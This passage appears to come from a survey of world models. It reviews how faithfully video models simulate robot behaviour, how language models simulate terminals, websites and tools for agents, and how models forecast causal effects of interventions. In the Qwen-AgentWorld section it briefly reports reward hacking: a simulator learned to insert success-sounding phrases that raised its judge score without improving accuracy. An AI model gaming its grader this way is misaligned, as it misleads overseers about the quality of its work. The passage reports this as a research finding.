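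Three annotators, who didn't know which model had made which video, judged videos of 160 altered movements. They found an implausible interaction between robot and object in 48.1% of the videos made before the extra training and in 6.25% of those made after it. A rival model, GE-Sim 2.0, had defects in 7.5% of its videos, only two more out of 160 than the model with extra training, so this kind of training may not be the only way to achieve a rate this low.

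Li and colleagues then tested whether the videos had the right outcomes. They ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator, for 240 episodes, and replayed the actions in DreamTrue and in an older model, Ctrl-World. DreamTrue's success rates differed from the simulator's by 7.1 points on average, and Ctrl-World's by 12.9. Of the 144 episodes that failed in the simulator, DreamTrue showed 12 as successes and Ctrl-World showed 26. The two models differ in both design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the counterfactual actions.

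The method also rewards plausible videos, even if they predict the wrong outcome. A video of a cup slipping from the gripper looks natural even if the real gripper would have held on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge receives only images, so when something blocks the view, it may reward an interaction that looks right but is physically wrong.

### How, when and under what conditions a policy fails

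Success rates leave out most of what a developer needs to know about a failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned models on this missing information, always in a closed loop. Its main experiments use RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, as the reference. The researchers first trained every model further on the same RoboTwin data. Five policies then attempted 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times each, in RoboTwin and in each learned model, starting from the same scenes. The researchers also ran the simulator a second time to measure how closely even a perfect model could be expected to match the first run.

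| Test | Simulator, second run | Seven learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates: correlation across policies | 0.942 | −0.307 to 0.597 |
| Type of failure: average error in frequency | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
| Stage of failure: correlation across policies | 0.903 | −0.123 to 0.095 |
| Which of two object positions is harder | 100% right | 49.1 to 68.5% right |
| Which of two orientations is harder | 95% right | 25.6 to 59.0% right |
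| Which of two sizes is harder | 100% right | 28.8 to 75.8% right |

The success-rate correlations in the first row are far below the 0.983 that Tu and colleagues found. The closed loop probably explains part of the difference, but the scoring method may also contribute. WorldFailBench computes a correlation within each task and then averages over tasks, which is a harder test than comparing overall success rates. Also, three of its five policies are versions of the same policy trained on different amounts of data.

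Two experts labelled each failed episode as a planning failure, such as going for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. In one example, the real robot drops a cloth, while the robot in the generated video tries to pick up the basket. Both count as failures, so comparing success rates would show no difference between them. But a developer who relied on the video would try to improve the policy's choice of targets when the problem is its grip.

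The experts also noted the stage at which each episode went wrong. When a policy called FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size, it failed at grasping the small block in 66% of episodes and at placing a block in 16%. In the videos from one model, DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. DW05 had the highest correlation of any model on success rate, at 0.597, but its correlation on the stage of failure was only 0.052.

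*Failure boundary.* The researchers looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy much less reliable. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps, ran the policy ten times at each step, and kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then fixed the list and remeasured each pair using ten new runs per condition, so that a lucky first measurement could not inflate the difference.

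In one pair, a policy always picks up a bottle turned by 60 degrees but never picks it up when it is turned by 80. Four of the seven models predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all models and pairs, 400 of 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the size of the change.

That percentage needs some care because the 420 predictions share the same 60 pairs, so they are far from independent. The researchers also chose the pairs because the changes were large, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to zero, so any model with sizeable errors would understate most of the changes. The models' failure to identify the harder condition is more informative, although a predicted tie counts as wrong, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a model did worse than guessing.

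Models that understate a change can also be too pessimistic. On LIBERO, another simulator, turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. In DreamDojo's versions of a task with two cans, the robot failed to grasp the first can in at least 98% of episodes, when the true figure was between 18% and 36%. An overseer who relied on these models would reject policies that work.

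Agreement was somewhat better on two tasks with a real humanoid robot, where the average error in the frequency of each failure type ranged from 9 to 24 points. No model was best at everything. A2World was the most accurate when the robot swept rubbish into a dustpan, but when the robot collected clothes, the failure frequencies A2World predicted were negatively correlated with the real ones across the four policies.

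### Choosing a policy and knowing its limits

A model can rank policies correctly while missing the conditions under which the best one fails. Suppose the bottle is turned past 70 degrees in a tenth of trials. Policy A picks it up 90% of the time at smaller angles but never past 70 degrees, while policy B succeeds 60% of the time at any angle. Overall, A succeeds in 81% of trials and B in 60%. A model that ignores the angle predicts 90% and 60%, which ranks the policies correctly with an average error of 4.5 percentage points. But it also ranks A higher when the bottle is turned past 70 degrees, where A always fails.

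Such a model would be good enough for choosing which candidates to test on a real robot. A mistake at this stage could mean wasted trials or a missed candidate, but real tests still come before release. HF-WM's results support this use, as does *Hydra-0*, which reproduced the ranking of five policies over 300 replayed episodes. Using a model this way saves less work than it may appear to, because somebody still has to collect data on the target robot. *ProWorld*'s evaluation required further training on recordings from the target robot, as well as real success rates for the same policies and tasks.

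None of the seven models located failure boundaries reliably, so they cannot be trusted for setting limits on where a policy may operate, such as "only use this robot on bottles turned by less than 70 degrees." They also made errors about the type and stage of failure, which makes them poor guides to what a developer should fix.

Little evidence so far supports using such a model to approve single actions. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues had a policy propose four short action sequences at each step, used HF-WM to predict the result of each, and carried out the one that a separate scoring model scored highest. Over 90 simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. The scoring model and the similarity of the four proposals may have limited the gain, but HF-WM's good record at ranking whole policies did not give it a large advantage at choosing actions.

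Release decisions depend on rare failures, and it matters a great deal whether a model misses these at random or systematically. On a real robot, 300 successes in a row would rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If a model showed a random 13.6% of failures as successes, the rate in *WALL-SS*, and made no other mistakes, 300 successes in the model would still rule out a failure rate above about 1.2%. But if it showed every failure with a tilted bottle as a success, even a million rollouts would not reveal those failures. WorldFailBench's results on failure boundaries suggest that at least some misses are systematic in this way.

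Success rates are also a poor measure of safety. Under WorldFailBench's instructions for judging videos, the judge counts an episode as a success once the robot reaches its goal, whatever happens afterwards, and does not assess whether the robot did the task properly. A robot that knocked over a lamp while sweeping up rubbish would pass. Even a model that matched every success rate in these studies might be wrong about how often robots break things or hurt people.

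Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on the video model Veo does address safety. The researchers edited scenes to provoke unsafe behaviour and looked for it in the generated videos. The model can be less accurate for this use, because people can check a suspected hazard in a controlled test on the real robot, and a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary test. If the search finds no hazard, though, that is reassuring only to the extent that the model has reliably reproduced known hazards, and a correlation between success rates doesn't measure how reliably it does so.

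## How faithfully do language models simulate the environments agents act in?

Many AI agents type commands into a terminal, click through websites or call software tools, and the replies they get are text. A language model can therefore simulate the environment by reading a description of the current situation and the agent's next action, then predicting the real system's reply. Chu and colleagues note that software suits this kind of simulation because its rules are explicit and nearly deterministic, so one can check predictions mechanically.

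Formally, the model samples the next observation o′ from

p(o′ | d, h, a),

where d describes the environment, h is the history of earlier actions and observations, and a is the new action. An observation usually shows only part of the state. A terminal displays the output of the last command but not the contents of the disk, which the simulator has to work out from the history.

The quickest way to build such a simulator is to prompt a general-purpose model to play the environment. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over many steps. A developer who has recordings of many sessions can train a model to predict each of the environment's replies from what came before it. Developers can also ask a language model to write a program that simulates the environment.

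### A deleted file

Suppose an agent runs `rm report.txt`, which deletes a file and prints nothing. Ten commands later it runs `cat report.txt` to display the file. The correct reply is an error message, because the file is gone. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why rereading past output isn't enough, since the deletion printed nothing. If the file's contents appeared earlier in the session, a language model may fail to track the change in state and print them again, even if it can explain what `rm` does.

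Now suppose the agent runs `rm reports`, where `reports` is a folder. The real command refuses to delete a folder unless the user adds an option. If a simulator prints nothing and treats the folder as gone from then on, it has the environment's rules wrong, even though its later outputs are consistent with the deletion it simulated.

One can tell which kind of error a simulator has made by stating the true situation just before the question and checking whether the reply becomes correct. The same test separated errors of law from errors of state in the lamp videos. An explicit list of existing files would prevent the error of state, while preventing the error of law takes documentation, or recordings in which the command fails. A simulator may also lack information that no rule or memory could supply, such as the contents of a file that nobody has opened yet.

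### Text games in 2024

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, ran the first quantitative test of language models as environment simulators. For 31 text games, they gave GPT-4 the complete current state, an action and, in most runs, the game's rules, and asked for the complete next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. It correctly predicted up to 77.1% of an action's direct effects, such as a tap turning on, and up to 49.7% of the changes that the environment then makes by itself, such as a cup filling under the tap.

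GPT-4 received the true state before each prediction, so it had nothing to remember. Giving it rules written by an expert raised its accuracy on changed states only from 54.1% to 59.9%, so missing rules explain few of its errors. It often failed to apply the rules, especially when they required arithmetic or scientific knowledge. Wang and colleagues calculated that, at 59.9% accuracy per step, a ten-step rollout would be free of errors less than 1% of the time.

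A year later, *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the same benchmark, with a reward for exact matches. The model's accuracy was 73.57% on steps that changed nothing and 33.14% on steps that changed something, or 57.01% overall. These figures imply that nothing changed in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that always copied the old state would have scored higher overall than the trained model.

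### Training on recorded sessions

Larger training sets made simple environments much easier to simulate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded GPT-4o in four environments for *From Word to World*: 40,000 sessions each in a household, a science laboratory and a text adventure, and 70,000 in an online shop. They added 160,000 single calls to software tools, then trained two small open models to predict how the environments and tools would reply. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly and correctly showed whether the task was complete.

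| Environment | Best prompted model, one step | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, one step | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (laboratory) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventure) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0% | 48.9% | – |

The prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received three examples. Some of their errors were probably only differences in wording, which a model trained on thousands of sessions can avoid. But wording doesn't explain all of the errors, because on a looser measure of shared words in tool calls, the trained model scored 79% and the prompted models at most 14%.

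The last column of the table measures long rollouts. An agent attempts tasks inside the simulator, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. Then

consistency ratio = success rate on replay / success rate when the agent works in the real environment.

The TextWorld results show why this test is a useful addition. With 70.6% accuracy per step, only about 3% of ten-step rollouts would match the real game exactly, yet replayed actions succeeded 92% as often as actions chosen in the real game. Most of the mismatches must have been harmless. But the ratio, like the success rates of robot policies, can hide errors about individual tasks and side effects.

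WebShop had the lowest ratio, mostly because the simulator lacked information about the shop's products and had to invent search results. Starting rollouts with real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1.

### Which behaviour the recordings cover

If a simulator is trained only on a capable agent's sessions, its training data contains few examples of a weaker agent's mistakes. One experiment tested whether this matters by comparing two SciWorld simulators, one trained on 4,000 sessions from GPT-4o and the other on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. On four agents from outside the training data, the average consistency ratio was 0.83 with the GPT-4o data and 0.91 with the mixed data. The ratio for the weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

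*From Word to World* concludes that diverse behaviour is crucial, but its results are uneven. GPT-4o-mini improved, but it solves so few tasks that the gain is about 20 successes instead of 12. The ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though the mixed data included Claude's own sessions.

*MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine learning experiments, gives a clearer reason to record failures. A simulator trained only on error-free runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the most important ones for a search to reject. *MLE-World* therefore keeps failed runs in its training data.

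In new layouts and new types of room, agents also succeeded about as often in the ALFWorld simulators as in the real game. However, the simulators received a full list of each room's contents, including what was inside closed cupboards, so they only had to apply familiar rules to a new list. That is easier than predicting how an unfamiliar appliance works.

### Seven kinds of software in one model

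In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained two models to simulate terminals, programming tools, web search, Android phones, websites, desktop computers, and tools that agents use through MCP, a common interface standard. For phones, websites and desktops, the models read and write a text description of the screen.

The training data included more than 10 million recorded sessions. The models first learned to predict replies directly and acquired general knowledge from texts on subjects such as law and medicine. They then learned from 7,094 examples to reason in writing before each prediction, and were finally trained with reinforcement learning. Nine tenths of the reward came from a language model acting as a judge, which compared predictions with real replies, and one tenth came from programs that checked for errors. During development, the simulator learned to add phrases such as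 "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. The programmed checks and a stricter judge reduced this behavior.

To measure fidelity, the team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 recorded steps. GPT-5.2 compares each predicted reply with the real one and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. On a 0 to 100 scale, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.71, up from 54.74 before the special training, and the smaller model rose from 47.73 to 56.39. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25. Web search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82, because a simulator can't deduce what is on the web.

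These scores are ratings on five criteria, not percentages of correct replies. The training reward used the same criteria, which may favour the trained models. A prediction can also look realistic but omit what matters to the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text simulators, describes predicted shop pages that look very like the real ones but leave out the product the agent needs. *MemWM* (2026) proposes a measure of whether predictions preserve such decisive facts.

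In another experiment, the Qwen Team ran reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone. The terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and scores also rose by 11.5 points for programming, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for tools. The team takes this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments respond. But the other gains appeared within ten training steps, and terminal sessions contain little about what a search engine would return. Better habits, such as keeping to the expected format, could explain much of the improvement.

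### What agents gain from a simulated environment

The Qwen Team also used the larger model as a practice environment for agents. An agent that practiced in about 4,000 simulated environments based on OpenClaw, a platform for digital assistants, improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When a general model simulated the environments instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8, so the simulator's special training helped.

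Practice with simulated tools didn't always help. It lowered the score on one benchmark, Tool Decathlon, from 32.4 to 31.5. When the team gave the simulator instructions for each session, including which errors to inject, the score rose to 36.1.

An agent can also benefit from a simulator that is wrong about the world. Qwen-AgentWorld generated search results about fictional companies and products, and agents trained on them became better at real searches. Their score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after similar training with a live search engine. The fictional results gave only partial answers, which taught the agents to open pages and read them. An agent's improvement after training in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that the simulator predicts real replies accurately.

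### Success that disappears on replay

Long and colleagues found that success in a simulator can be very misleading. They prompted a language model to simulate the game ALFWorld and had an agent attempt 100 tasks in the simulation. The agent succeeded in 97% of them, but only 3% of its action sequences worked in the real game. The same agent succeeded in 93% when it worked in the real game from the start.

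In one case, the agent used the command "put", which the real game doesn't support. The simulator reported success and its later replies were consistent with that, so the agent got no signal that it should have used "move". Like the simulator that let `rm` delete a folder, this one applied a wrong rule and then consistently tracked the incorrect state that resulted.

The paper's own system, Trace2Env, needs no training. A language model first turns recorded sessions into a "worldbook" of commands, rules and real examples. During a simulation, a second model uses the worldbook and keeps a separate record of what is true in the current session. It outputs a reply and a list of proposed changes to the record, and a program checks the changes before saving them. In the deleted-file example, the rules would describe how `cat` behaves, and the record would show that `report.txt` no longer exists.

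In Trace2Env's version of ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in fewer tasks (88%), but 85% of its action sequences worked on replay. Across only 40 SciWorld tasks, replay success rose from 45% to 60%. Trace2Env supplied both rules and a state record, so these results don't show how much each contributed. One-step tests on seven other environments evaluated the two separately. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, plain prompting scored 69.5 out of 100, adding the state record gave 70.8, adding the worldbook gave 74.4, and the full system scored 75.9. The record probably matters more in long rollouts, since each one-step test starts from the true history.

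### Looking ahead before acting

An agent can also use a simulator to plan while it works. WebDreamer does this on websites, using a single general-purpose model to predict the page each candidate action would lead to and score it. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, WebDreamer gets worse as it predicts further ahead. A later system that gives the model relevant tutorials stays useful up to three steps ahead on computer tasks.

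In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) simulate whole attempts at a task instead. The agent makes 1, 4 or 16 attempts in the simulator, the same model judges which one went best, and the researchers report how often the chosen attempt succeeds in the real environment. The tasks cover customer service, everyday apps and office work. The simulator can send the real system up to six read-only queries per step. The table gives success rates for one underlying model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, averaged over eight groups of tasks.

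| Simulator | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 11.3% | 16.6% | 21.2% |
| Trained (the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld) | 31.4% | 41.9% | 48.9% |
| With read-only access | 44.6% | 53.3% | 61.3% |

The first column shows results from a single attempt, with no selection, so its differences come from the attempts themselves. An agent that receives a false reply from a simulator plans its next steps around it. Choosing among 16 attempts helped with every simulator, but 16 attempts in the prompted simulator still did worse than one in either of the others. Attempts in copies of the real environment worked better than attempts in any simulator, so simulation mainly makes sense where such copies are unavailable.

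Read-only access helps most when one fact leads to another. To predict the reply to a refund request, a simulator may have to read a customer's record to find the account, the account to find the policy, and the policy to find an exception. Li, Inan and colleagues prove that if each of D lookups reveals which of K items to read next, a simulator that reads one item at a time needs at most D + 1 reads. One that must choose everything to read in advance needs at least

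(1 − δ − 1/β) K^D

reads, where δ is the acceptable error rate and β is the number of bits of information it is looking for. With three lookups, ten items at each, an error rate of 5% and 20 bits, that is 4 reads against 900. Real systems usually offer hints about where to look, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

These reads show the real system as it was before the simulated attempt began. If the agent has deleted `report.txt` only in the simulation, the file is still on the real disk, and a simulator that relies only on that disk will return its contents. Read-only access supplies missing information, but the simulator still has to keep a record of simulated changes and combine it with what it reads.

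Running more simulations doesn't always help an agent. *From Word to World* let agents in WebShop simulate a purchase before committing to it. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. The paper's explanation is that repeated checks make the agent's behaviour less like the sessions the simulator was trained on.

### Simulators written as code

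The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a language model that simulates the world from one that builds a simulation for a computer to run. A program for deleting files could begin like this:

```python
def delete(files, name):
    if name not in files:
        return files, "No such file"
    return files - {name}, ""
```

A function that simulates deleting a file takes the set of existing files and returns the new set and the text to display. Once it has removed `report.txt`, the file stays deleted for the rest of the session. The function always gives the same output for the same input, and it takes very little compute. For these reasons, *TESS* (2026), a system for planning household tasks, has a language model write two functions for each type of action, one to check whether the action is possible and one to work out its effects.

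Developers can test such programs against recordings. *ProDVI* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a language model writes a simulator, runs it on unit tests and recorded trajectories, and repairs whatever fails. *Mind-Studio* (2026) extends the check to several steps by comparing the program's predicted screens with those of real Atari games, pixel by pixel. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that this rewriting can take a lot of computation, but most of it happens before the simulator is in use.

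Simulators written as code have done well where the rules are complete and written down. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a 2025 study in which a language model translated the rules of games into Python, and a search program used that code to choose moves. This system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games.

Rules can pass the tests and still be wrong. The function above ignores permissions, so it will delete a protected file that a real system wouldn't. If nobody tried to delete a protected file in the recorded sessions, the function passes every test, just as the wrong model of the heater matched every line of the thermostat's log. But a programmer can read the function, notice the missing check and add it. The weights of a trained network can't be read and corrected in this way. *Code World Model* (2026) calls rules written as code "inspectable, testable, and revisable".

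Code is less suitable where replies depend on broad knowledge. A short program can track a shopping basket, but it can't determine which products a shop would show for "something warm for a wet weekend". *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* therefore recommends code for fixed rules and language models for open-ended behaviour, and calls combinations of the two underexplored.

Trace2Env is one such combination, and the simulator with read-only access is another. If an agent replaces a name throughout a long document, this simulator reads the document, replaces the name with a few lines of Python and returns the output, so the language model doesn't risk changing the text by retyping it. When Li, Inan and colleagues removed the Python tool, success rates fell on all three benchmarks, and simulating more attempts didn't fully offset the drop.

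## Can language models forecast the effects of things that have not happened?

Developers can check a simulated terminal by typing the same command into a real one. A central bank deciding whether to cut interest rates cannot try both options, so it needs a forecast of the effects of each. Language models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. It is harder to establish whether they can forecast the effects of a decision, partly because people can easily ask them a different question by mistake.

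### Learning of a rate cut and making one

Suppose a financial crisis has a 20% chance of happening next year. The central bank usually cuts interest rates in a crisis and rarely cuts them otherwise, and a cut lowers the risk of recession whether or not there is a crisis.

| | Probability | Bank cuts rates | Recession risk with a cut | Recession risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 20% | 90% of the time | 50% | 60% |
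| No crisis | 80% | 10% of the time | 8% | 10% |

If we learn that the bank has cut rates, a crisis becomes much more likely. The chance of a cut is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and crises account for 0.18 of that. So

P(recession | cut) = (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.08) / 0.26 = 37%.

The same calculation gives 11% without a cut. Anyone who used these two numbers to decide whether to cut rates would conclude that a cut more than triples the risk.

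To find out what a cut does, we have to keep the chance of a crisis at 20% whatever the bank decides. In Pearl's notation, where do(…) marks an intervention,

P(recession | do(cut)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 16.4%,

P(recession | do(no cut)) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 20%.

The first pair of numbers are *conditional forecasts* and the second pair are *causal forecasts*.

This problem arises in practice with language models. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a US law to pause the training of advanced AI. The model's forecast was a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over a billion dollars if the law passed and an 8% chance if it didn't. Its explanation was that such a law was so unlikely (1.5%) that its passage would probably mean some shock had already happened. This is sensible as a conditional forecast,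 but it would badly mislead a politician deciding whether to back the law.

Two conditional forecasts can also be nearly identical when the decision affects the outcome. If the bank cut rates in only 15% of crises, the risk of recession would be 19.5% after a cut and 19.6% without one, even though cutting would still lower the risk by 3.6 points. The documentation in FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes nearly identical forecasts as a sign that the condition "does not actually bear on the outcome", which is unsafe if the reader takes this to mean that the condition has no causal effect.

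One remedy is to make a separate conditional forecast for each combination of background circumstances and then average them, as the calculation above does for crisis and no crisis. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is absurdly many to ask of a person but feasible for an AI. The method works only if the list includes every common cause of the decision and the outcome. If the list leaves out the crisis, the answer is again 37%.

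FutureSearch's remedy is to tell the model to imagine advising the decision-maker in person. It limits this to cases where one identifiable person supplies the context and will soon make a decision they can't easily reverse, such as when a foundation awards a grant. Its evidence is that the model's reasoning resembles a good adviser's, and it gives no comparison with measured effects.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

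ForecastBench, the leading comparison of AI and human forecasters, scores predictions about future events once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

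The human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that they came from individuals who worked largely alone and updated little. But a direct contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually.

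These results don't establish that forecasts about interventions are accurate, because the wrong answer can get a better score than the right one. Suppose two forecasters know all the probabilities in the rate-cut example, but neither can tell whether a crisis is coming. One gives the conditional forecasts and the other gives the causal ones. The table shows their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

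| Forecaster | Recession risk with and without a cut | Bank decides as usual | Coin toss decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 37% and 11% | 0.135 | 0.174 |
| Causal | 16.4% and 20% | 0.152 | 0.149 |

As long as the bank makes decisions as it usually does, the conditional forecaster is more accurate, and a benchmark built from real events would rank it first. A forecaster may therefore score well by knowing what usually accompanies a rate cut. Even that knowledge may stop being useful once a new policy changes what people expect, which is the point of the Lucas critique.

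AI forecasters may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found a significant gap in the systems of the time.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives a treatment, as in the last column of the table. Conditional and causal forecasts are then the same, so one can score a causal forecast against the experiment's result.

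Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had it simulate how people would respond under each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. The later journal version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), reports that correlations stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't be the main explanation. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

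The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study. Correlation doesn't measure this exaggeration. If four messages shift opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is perfect, but the average error is 2.5 points, the same as predicting no effect for any message. A campaign could use such a model to pick the best message, but not to decide whether that message is worth paying for. Halving the predictions would fix this only if the model exaggerated the effects in the next experiment by the same factor.

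Newer models are much better at forecasting the size of effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies and asked them for numerical forecasts of the effects. The table covers 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, so if exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an error of 0.053 is about 0.8 points.

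| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | – | – | 0.040 |

Part of Astra's error comes from noise in the experiments. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's squared error was less than half that of forecasting the average effect. Most of the models were also fairly well calibrated. For five of the six, between 75 and 83% of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

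*Leakage*, meaning that a model has already been exposed to the result, is the main threat to tests like this. Vivalt used only papers that appeared after each model's training cutoff, gave the models no web access, and asked them to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the sample but some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures, so asking can detect leaks. Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half the total, because leakage should make the error on some papers suspiciously small. The models still forecast the rest better than the average effect did.

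Test sets that rely on dates soon become outdated. *InterveneBench* (2026), which asks models to design studies of real policies, set aside 74 papers from 2025 to guard against memorisation. This safeguard doesn't work for GPT-6 Astra, whose knowledge runs to the end of April 2026. Questions about events that haven't happened yet can't leak in this way, but *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* notes that nobody can repeat such a test, because the world keeps changing.

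Vivalt's sample also favours predictable studies. It includes only studies with detailed plans, and those with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. Nearly all were randomised experiments. Among the 39 candidate papers, only two were *natural experiments*, which compare places that a policy reached with places it didn't. One was about phone bans in schools and the other about limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Two studies are too few to show how well models forecast policies outside a trial.

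### Realistic people who respond wrongly

Many researchers check a simulated population by asking whether its answers look like those of real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared this check with how accurately the simulations estimated treatment effects. They used an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested 11 ways to change attitudes and behaviour on climate change. Three language models, all small and now old, simulated each person's answers.

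On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points per person, about the same as simple regressions fitted to the survey. But when the models predicted the effects of the interventions, their errors averaged about 9 points, twice those of the regressions. Errors were largest for what people did, rather than what they believed. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11 among real people but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, so the model seems to have inferred behaviour partly from attitudes.

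Li and Ji then chose prompts by how well the simulated answers matched those of the untreated group, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The prompt that matched best showed each model examples of similar respondents, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. In one, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. As with the thermostat's log, the problem is that data from people who never received an intervention can't show what it does. A prompt that asked the models to reason from a psychological theory gave more accurate estimates, but the comparison with the untreated group didn't consistently favour it.

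Effects that depend on circumstances may be even harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects from 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. According to *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025), GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of published field experiments with roughly 78% accuracy, but did worse on studies about gender or in non-Western countries. Those experiments were already public, so GPT-4's accuracy may partly reflect memorized results.

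Results in other sciences are mixed. *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which language models predicted neuroscience results better than human experts did. But Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate progress in AI research every year.

### Replaying a saved game

Researchers can restart a strategy game with one thing changed, which they can't do with a real war. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the game Freeciv, in which several civilisations grow, trade and fight. A language model reads a report on the state of the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, whether a civilisation's treasury will exceed some amount 30 turns later. The researchers then copy the saved game, make one change and play on. In pilot tests, they either turned a civilisation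 into a republic or gave it 500 gold.

All nine models forecast the altered games somewhat better when they were told of the change. To check that they weren't just responding to the word "if", the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a meaningless condition. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 with no condition to 0.165, whereas the condition about the republic raised it to 0.360. This suggests that the model responded to what had changed, but it doesn't show that the response was accurate, since always answering 50% would score 0.25.

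Even in a game, measuring small effects takes many replays. Estimating the 3.6-point benefit of a rate cut with a standard error of one point would take about 3,000 runs with the cut and 3,000 without. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each game with different random seeds to compare forecasts with how often each outcome occurs, rather than with a single outcome.

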